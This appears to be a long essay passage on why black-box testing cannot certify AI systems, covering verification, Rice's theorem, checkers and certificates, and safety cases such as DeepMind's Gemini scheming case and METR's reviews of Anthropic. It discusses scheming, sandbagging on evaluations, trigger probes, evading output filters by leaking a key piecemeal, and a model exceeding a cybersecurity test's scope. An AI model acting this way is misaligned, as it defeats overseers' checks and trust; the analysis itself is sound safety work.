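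Even tolerant certification is impossible for some classes of classifiers. In one such class, each classifier labels a single point 1 and all others 0, so a tester can query any finite number of points and still miss the exceptional one. This class has a lower VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory, than the class of straight lines. A low VC dimension helps with learning to predict typical inputs, but it does not make a class easier to certify.

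### Theories of software testing

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975) showed that passing a single set of tests proves an ordinary program correct if the method for choosing tests meets two conditions. The first, consistency, is that the program passes either all the test sets the method allows or none of them. The second is that, if the program has an error, at least one allowed test set reveals it. An error would therefore make the program fail one allowed set, and by consistency it would fail them all, so passing any one of them rules out an error. It is hard to show that a method meets both conditions without already knowing whether the program is correct.

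William Howden (1976) called a test set reliable if passing it implies that the program is correct. Every program has a small reliable test set, because one failing input is enough for a faulty program and any set is enough for a correct one. But Howden proved that no general procedure, short of trying all the inputs, can find a reliable set for every program.

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) compared this idea with one that does not require knowing the correct program. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, explain that a test set is adequate if it distinguishes the program from every alternative in a stated set that behaves differently. If at least one of the alternatives is correct, a program that passes an adequate test set must be correct too. The set of alternatives has the same role as the model class in the rest of the theory.

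Bergadano and Gunetti use this to generate tests automatically. Their procedure learns an alternative program that fits all the tests so far, looks for an input on which the alternative and the program being tested differ, and adds that input to the tests. It repeats this until no alternatives remain. In one of their examples, the programmer lists four optional lines of code, which gives 16 alternatives. Each new test eliminates at least one alternative, so at most 16 tests are needed. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, so their software searches for a difference only for a limited time.

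Mutation testing gets its alternatives from the program itself. A tester makes small changes (mutations) to the code and checks whether the tests detect them. Suppose a program should accept anyone aged 18 or over, and the possible errors are other comparisons, such as "over 18" or "exactly 18". Tests at ages 17, 18 and 19 distinguish the correct comparison from the five other standard ones. They would miss a program that also accepts anyone aged exactly 7, because it isn't among the alternatives.

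Two assumptions connect these small changes to real errors. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs. In *Generation of test cases for simple Prolog programs*, Kilpeläinen and Mannila make this exact by listing a class of possible errors and assuming that the program contains no others. Under that assumption, their tests are enough to ensure that the program is correct. The coupling effect is the assumption that tests which catch each mutation on its own will also catch combinations of mutations. Bergadano and Gunetti note that people usually state it as a tendency, in which case it supports confidence in a program but doesn't prove the program correct.

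Bernot (1992) points out in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* that the size of a test set depends on the strength of the hypotheses behind it. One common hypothesis is that a program that works on all inputs up to a certain size also works on larger ones. This would be reasonable for an adding circuit that treats every column alike, but it was false for the language models in Barman and colleagues' experiment, which did much worse on long sums than on short ones.

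### Are trained networks regular enough?

Large neural networks do not obviously belong to any of these classes. The competent programmer hypothesis doesn't apply, because nobody wrote the network's weights as a near-copy of a correct program. A language model with limited memory is a finite-state machine, but it has at least as many states as there are texts it can distinguish.

The design of a network doesn't guarantee smoothness either. Many networks are built from units that output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Three such units are enough to add a spike to a function of one variable:

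[r(x − a) − 2r(x − a − w) + r(x − a − 2w)] / w,

where r is the unit's function. This expression is 0 everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it rises to 1 and falls again. Choosing a small w makes the spike as narrow as we like, at the cost of large weights. A tester who knows the design but not the weights therefore can't exclude it.

Training might still favour regular functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2018) repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed on the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, so if all had been equally likely, the same one would almost never have appeared twice. Some appeared many times, and these tended to be simple. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that simple functions take up a large share of the possible weight settings, which helps explain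 why trained networks generalise well.

A bias like this makes any particular hidden failure unlikely, but many are possible. Suppose the chance that training produces a function halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. With 40-bit inputs, it takes 40 bits to specify the input on which a system breaks its rule, and perhaps another 10 to say that an exception exists and what the system does there. Each system with one exception is then 2^50 times less likely than a flawless one. But there are 2^40 inputs, so all the systems with one exception are together about a thousandth (1/2^10) as likely as the flawless one. A billion passed tests would rule out fewer than one in a thousand of these exceptions. The figure of 10 bits is invented, and nobody knows the right one for a real network, but longer inputs would not change the result.

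In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy also found direct evidence of irregularity. They took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence and changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, so its confidence in "gibbon" had risen by at least 57 percentage points. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 145. With a margin of 0.5, a grid of tests would need 145 values for each of the picture's roughly 150,000 numbers, which isn't much better than trying all 256 values the file format allows.

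Language models have had isolated failures too. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain tokens from their own vocabulary of about 50,000. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", one model answered "distribute". This probably happened because the tokens appeared in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost never in the training text. Nobody had planted these failures, and a tester who tried ordinary words would have had no reason to suspect them. Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by examining how related models represented tokens internally.

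These examples show that ordinary training can produce functions with abrupt exceptions, although they are older than today's models and developers can correct such failures once they know about them. Some exceptions are desirable, since a model that learned only the regular rules of English would write "goed" instead of "went". The bias towards simplicity is a reason to expect fewer hidden failures than counting functions would suggest, but it doesn't justify excluding every system with a hidden failure from the model class.

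### Testing the assumption itself

The hidden-failure argument also applies to the assumption, so a tester cannot use some queries to check it and the rest to check the rule. Suppose a box computes a parity function and the tester leaves an input untried. If inputs have at least two bits, changing the box's answer to that input gives a box that computes no parity function but produces the same transcript. A deterministic tester who can always tell whether a box computes a parity function must therefore try every input, as they would to check the original rule directly.

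Finite tests can't confirm the other assumptions either. Two nearby inputs with very different outputs show that a Lipschitz constant is large, but no finite set of comparisons shows that it is small, because a steeper slope could lie between the tested points. Similarly, tests can show that a machine has at least 12 states, but not that it has no more than 12. Scovel and Steinwart estimate from test data how far the inputs can move the score, but they still need other, weaker assumptions in place of known limits.

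The support therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as how people built the system. Engineers can, for example, constrain each layer of a network during training so that the whole network's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 10. Covering every possible picture would still take 10^d tests, which is impractical. But if the network's score on a picture has a margin of 0.5, a single query is enough to prove that no change of less than 0.05 to that picture's pixels can make the network break the rule.

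## What inspecting the system or checking its outputs adds

The flawless system and its faulty near-copy in the hidden-failure argument produce the same transcript, but their code differs. Someone who can read the code, or a network's weights, may be able to tell them apart without trying the failing input. Another option is to leave the system uncertified and check each answer before anyone relies on it.

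### Rice's theorem

Reading a program's code does not always show what the program will do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word, but not to facts about the program's text, such as its length.

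The proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could tell, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code. G runs forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is therefore wrong about G, so no such algorithm exists.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that must never open a safe. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M in isolation and then opens the safe if M stops. The new program obeys the rule exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could recognise every program that obeys the rule would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem follows in much the same way, with other behaviours in place of opening the safe.

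Even a short program can be hard to judge when all its code is visible. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will ever open the safe, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

Rice's theorem and the query argument are separate limits. The query argument applies even to a calculator with 10,000 possible inputs, and unlimited computing power does not help, because the tester has no information about the inputs they haven't tried. Someone with the code has all the information, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it follows the rule. The theorem applies only when the programs have no limit on their running time and memory. If a program accepts finitely many inputs and always stops, anyone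 with enough time can run it on every input.

Nor does the theorem prevent proofs about particular programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops will obviously never open a safe.

### Verifying a fixed neural network

A neural network with fixed weights, a limited input length and ordinary computer arithmetic has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the same is true of a language model with a fixed context window.

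Proving that a network always follows a rule may take too long to be practical. Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks whose units replace negative numbers with 0 is NP-complete. This means that a failing input can be checked quickly once found, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete when every layer has only four units. Großmann also reports a 2026 proof that verifying one idealised kind of transformer belongs to a much harder class of problems, in which the memory needed can grow exponentially.

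Many real cases are easier than the worst case. Verifiers avoid trying inputs one at a time by calculating with whole ranges. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

h₁ = r(x), h₂ = r(x − 0.5), output = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1,

where r replaces negative numbers with 0. The rule is that the output never falls below 0. Over the whole range of x, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is too weak to prove the rule, because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single x produces both.

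The verifier can then split the range in half. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the output is at least 0.1. If x is at least 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the output is again at least 0.1. These two calculations prove the rule for every x from 0 to 1. In a large network, however, the number of pieces can double with each unit the verifier has to split.

Agarwal tested the range method without splitting on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region, but for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as evidence that a fast verifier that never certifies a false claim must fail to certify some true ones. But the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points,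 so it may have broken the rule in the part of the region that the method did not certify. A verifier that splits ranges could probably determine quickly whether a network this small broke the rule.

An annual competition shows what current tools can attempt. Each problem has a network, a range of inputs and a rule about the outputs, and a tool must either prove that the rule holds or produce an input that breaks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. Tools gained ten points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. They had at most six hours for each set of problems, on a machine with no more than one graphics processor.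 α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with splitting, won in both years.

The problems in both years included ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. One widely studied rule is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, was at the other extreme in size. The rule for image classifiers is usually that changing a given picture by up to a set amount does not alter its label. A proof of this rule covers only small variations of that picture, so it does not show that the network recognises cats in general. The largest open language models have about a trillion weights, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, and the rules people want them to follow are much harder to write down.

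A proof about a network can also fail to hold for the network that people run, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round. Earlier competitions accepted failing inputs that met the problem's conditions only approximately, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran failing inputs on a fixed version of the software, and an input could refute another tool's proof only if it broke the rule exactly. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on borderline inputs can still depend on rounding. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have developed an independent way to check the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces.

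### Do undecidability theorems rule out certified AI?

Some recent papers use these results to argue that nobody can certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Agarwal argues that no verifier can always finish in a reasonable time without ever certifying a misaligned system or rejecting an aligned one. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result. It is sound if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

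Agarwal also claims that the limit would hold even if they did. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input x is greater than a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal argues that a verifier cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 without querying an input between them. This is true of a black-box tester, but a verifier that can read the weights only has to compare θ with 0.05. The argument is therefore another version of the query argument and doesn't establish a limit on inspection.

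Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for any one fixed finite system, although the calculation may be impractically long. An engineer usually wants to certify just one particular system.

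The paper also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether the modified system will still be safe. This does not support its conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose the rule is "always answer, and never answer 5", and each modification adds 1 to every answer. This modification meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns a program that always answers 4 into one that always answers 5. But a program that starts by always answering 6 will go on to answer 7, then 8, then 9, so its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line proof shows that it never breaks the rule.

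In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but point out that engineers choose which systems to build. Engineers can start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways proven to preserve safety. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes in a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers does too. Engineers could build and certify infinitely many systems this way.

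Gumbau Mezquita objects that considering just finite, halting systems merely moves the difficulty to the set of all such systems. This does not refute the reply, because a builder has to certify only the system being built.

Despite the paper's title, halting alone does not make it decidable whether a system always follows a rule. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and give a forbidden answer if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives the forbidden answer means solving the halting problem for M. The question is decidable for Melo and colleagues' networks because their inputs also have a fixed length.

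This approach also needs properties that still hold when parts are combined. Finishing on time is such a property, but harmlessness often isn't, because two answers that are harmless separately may together explain how to do something dangerous. Nobody has a set of parts from which they could build a capable language model and prove that it never gives dangerous help.

### Imperfect probes

Few researchers who inspect large models try to prove rules about them. Many use probes, small programs that predict from a network's internal activity whether some hidden state is present. Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* analyses a probe that indicates whether an input has activated a trigger. Let α₁ be the probability that the probe detects an active trigger, and α₀ the probability that it correctly indicates that no trigger is active. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ +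 α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses at random.

Srivastava states that a tester can estimate the average risk in use to within ε_R, with probability at least 1 − η, by collecting

m ≥ 18 / (γ² ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

random inputs from use and the same number from testing. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 62,000 of each if the probe is right 90 per cent of the time. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, the number rises to about 3.9 million.

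The formula assumes that the trigger is either fully active or inactive. It also assumes that the tester can sample inputs from real use and knows the probe's accuracy, which usually requires examples of the trigger.

The proof also contains a mistake. The method corrects the average harm on flagged and unflagged inputs for the probe's errors, but doesn't allow for the different sizes of the two groups. If 10 per cent of inputs activate the trigger, both in testing and in use, and the system causes harm on all of them and on no others, the true risk is 10 per cent. But with a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, the estimate settles at about 1.2 per cent, no matter how many inputs the tester collects.

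A tester can correct the formula by weighting the two groups. But the number of samples needed then depends on how rare the trigger is in tests, because the tester still has to observe the system while the trigger is active. Even a correct estimate would be an average, so it could not certify that the system always follows a rule.

### Checking one answer at a time

Someone who needs one correct answer can check that answer without establishing that the system is always right. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers, which assess a program's answer to a single input. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer with high probability. If the answer is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability, however the program works internally. It doesn't have to detect errors on other inputs.

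Checking an answer can be much easier than computing it. Multiplying the Pentium's most famous wrong quotient by the divisor gives a number 256 less than the original dividend, which reveals the error. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a user can choose a random column r of a thousand 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes at most three million multiplications and exposes a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million.

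A checker may also query the program on other inputs, as in Blum and Kannan's best-known example. A program reports that two graphs, G and H, which are diagrams of points joined by lines, are not the same graph with the points relabelled. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and asks the program whether the result is a relabelled copy of G. If the program is always right, its answers match every coin toss. But if its report is false, shuffled copies of G and H look alike, so each answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the toss. The chance that 20 answers in a row match is about one in a million. A few black-box queries are enough here because the checker is checking only one answer.

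### Correcting a mostly correct program

For some functions, a user can turn a program that is correct on most inputs into one that is reliable on every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method, called self-correction, alongside their linearity test.

Suppose a box should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. For the input 20, the right answer is 39, but the box returns 0. It is correct on all other inputs from 0 to 100. Write P(x) for the box's answer to x. A user who wants the answer for x = 20 picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and computes

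P(x + r) − P(r),

again taking remainders after division by 101. If r is 33, the box returns P(53) = 68 and P(33) = 29, and the difference is 39, which is correct.

The method uses the identity 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x. Each of r and x + r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so each query is a random input even if the box always fails on x. For x = 20, the result is wrong only if r is 0 or 20, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. If the user makes 11 independent attempts and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about one in 40 million.

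With self-correction, random tests can bound the chance of error on every input. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 299 random tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that a box fails on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. If it does fail that rarely, each self-corrected attempt is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time on any input, and repeated attempts can make the error as small as the user likes. The tester has then certified the box and the correction procedure together, without looking inside the box or testing most of its inputs.

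The box must compute a fixed function, because a box that remembered earlier queries could pass the tests and fail later. The user also needs a reliable way to add and subtract. Most importantly, the function must have a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to replace a dangerous request to a chatbot with several random requests and combine the answers into a safe one.

### Certificates

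A system can also make its answers easier to check by supplying evidence with them. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that produce each result with a certificate that others can verify. For example, the product 83 × 97 certifies that 8,051 is not prime. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

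Some certificates cover infinitely many cases. For example, to prove that a program always stops, it suffices to find a quantity that is never negative and falls by at least 1 at every step. *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) describes using simulated runs of a system to train neural networks that represent certificates of correctness. The network may be wrong about situations outside those runs, so a symbolic method must then prove that the certificate is valid in order to establish the rule.

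A certificate is useful only where its conditions hold. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate that limits how much a language system's numerical representation of a text can change when the text is edited. The necessary condition held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries.

The Riemann hypothesis is the rule that all of the infinitely many "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, but that did not prove the rule. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language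 in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran further computer checks that confirmed the result and a later, 76,000-line version of the proof. He described them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

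The proof could be checked without certifying Claude, because the verdict depends on the proof and not on the model's record. The proof would be just as good if Claude had written a thousand faulty ones first. Anyone relying on the result still needs to trust the checking software and confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The certificate covers only this proof, so Claude's next one needs its own check, and most of what people ask a language model cannot be checked in Lean.

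### What a checker can enforce

Melo and colleagues describe a system in which a judge program checks every answer before the user sees it and replaces any answer it rejects with a fixed one that the judge accepts. The combined system's outputs then always pass the judge's check, even if the model contains a trigger that no tester would find. But if the judge rejects too many answers, the system becomes useless.

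Checking outputs guarantees only the property that the judge tests. A filter that blocks every output containing the key ensures that the system never prints the key in its normal form, but the model could still print it backwards or reveal it one character at a time over several answers. To enforce the rule "never reveals the key", someone has to define "reveals" precisely enough for a program to check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Großmann also cites a 2026 proof that some language models can have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can be computationally infeasible too.

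If the output is itself a program, as an AI agent's output often is, checking it runs into the halting problem. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who may read and study such a program for as long as necessary, but must approve or refuse it on finite evidence that a machine can check. If the rule is "never open the safe", there is such evidence against every unsafe program, for example the step at which it opens the safe. But no system of such evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. Two other rules are harder to check: a public report must not depend on a secret, and every request must eventually get an answer. No such system can identify all the programs that comply with either rule, or all those that don't.

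Adding more rules does not remove the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any n-bit rulebook that never approves a bad program also fails to approve some good program only slightly longer than n bits. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any rule by running the program until time runs out, but a gatekeeper that is always right must use nearly all of that time on some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the problem comes from specially constructed programs and is not typical.

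A gatekeeper can still enforce the rule by refusing some safe programs. For instance, it could accept only programs that have no loops and call only operations on an approved list. A simple check of the text then shows that an accepted program never opens the safe, provided no approved operation does. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves under what conditions a checkable list can include every program the gatekeeper must accept and none that it must refuse.

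Rules about the physical world raise a different problem, because a proof can cover only a mathematical description of the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain design errors in the computer that helped it land. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself.

Some advocates of provably safe AI hope to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful. Such a proof would require a precise model of what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, researchers were close to their limit when simulating a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. With present knowledge, engineers could prove that a machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but they could not prove that the list includes every dangerous sequence.

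## What safety evaluations of AI models can claim

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cause serious harm, so a developer who wants to release one has to argue that the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind about a particular system in a particular setting. Its author divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil rigs long before AI companies did. For AI models, much of the evidence comes from black-box tests.

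### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so they argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company.

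The argument has two premises, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe it:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it is running in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

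The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first with threat modelling and earlier research. It supported the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro chances to evade oversight or remove constraints on itself. The model did not reliably succeed, and DeepMind inferred that it lacked these abilities.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks the abilities needed for sabotage only if a model with those abilities would rarely fail. Suppose a model without the abilities fails 95 per cent of the time. If a model with them would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure divides the odds that the model has them by 19. If a capable model would fail half the time, a failure only roughly halves the odds. A capable model might fail that often because the tasks differ from real sabotage or because it deliberately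 underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is a particular problem here because a model with good situational awareness is most able to recognise the test and fail it on purpose.

### The external review

The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but doubted both premises.

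The reviewers challenged DeepMind's first premise by citing disasters that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls below the billion-dollar threshold for severe harm that the reviewers adopted. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model without stealth could do such damage on purpose. But DeepMind's premise depends on ordinary oversight stopping all but the most skilled saboteurs, and these cases show how much damage a single bad change can do once it gets past ordinary controls.

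On the second premise, the reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. They gave no numerical likelihoods, because they thought any figures would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

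The reviewers' most general objection was that black-box tests "cannot on their own provide the level of assurance" that such a high-stakes decision requires. They based this on experience in other safety-critical industries rather than on a theorem, but the arithmetic supports them. Even showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The reviewers also complained that DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging. They were right, but no finite set of black-box tests could have proved it.

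DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. DeepMind's own paper comes closest to a reply. In it, DeepMind listed several ways the argument might fail but said the argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not estimated those risks or explained why they were acceptable. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions, and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

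### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument, in eight claims, about the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Nearly all the claims are about what is likely. For example, the first is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities or recognising tests more often than it believes.

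In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

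Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing.

METR's conclusion therefore rests on the same kind of premise as DeepMind's case, that the models cannot yet do the worst things. As models improve, evidence for this goes out of date and becomes harder to collect. In June, METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR said it could not find a limit with these tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model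 sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A conclusion can also be right when the evidence offered for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research,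 and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in an important field. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers publish test results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and in longer risk reports. Most statements about testing in these documents fit one of four patterns.

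| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "We found a failure" | A record of the input, output and set-up, and a clear statement of the rule that the model broke |
| "The failure rate is below this bound" | Independent random tests from a stated distribution, a reliable judge and a confidence level |
| "We searched in this way and found no failure" | A description of the search, and evidence that it would have found such failures |
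| "The model never does X" | A test of every input, a proof, a well-supported assumption that narrows the model class, or a safeguard that blocks X whatever the model does |

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs. One such run would have been enough to show that the model does not always stay within scope. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for its failure rate in that test is about 10 to 36 per cent. This is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because few users give the model such a task with its safeguards off.

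Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good example of a report that states how much searching was done. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

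Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but a search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four also had much in common, since they all occurred in tests built by the same contractor. A search that finds these reliably could be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

When evaluators describe their testing effort, readers can also judge a result that depends on limited access. METR (2026) stated that its assessment for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR's own testing used a small number of tasks over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These details keep readers from mistaking the assessment for a long independent search.

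The claim that a model will never break a rule is easiest to defend when something other than the model enforces the rule. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot send messages over the internet, however it behaves. Someone still has to check that the computer is disconnected, as Anthropic's four incidents involving accidental internet access show.

DeepMind's main claim shows how wording can go further than the evidence. In short, it was:

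> Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming.

The tests would support something closer to this:

> On the 16 tests we designed, with the tools and instructions we describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or remove constraints on itself. We have not ruled out deliberate underperformance. We believe severe harm by scheming would require both stealth and situational awareness, but we have not tested this.

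The new version reports what the model did, names the main alternative explanation, and separates the test results from the theory that makes them important. It is also less reassuring, which a reader deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know.

### What regulators ask of testing

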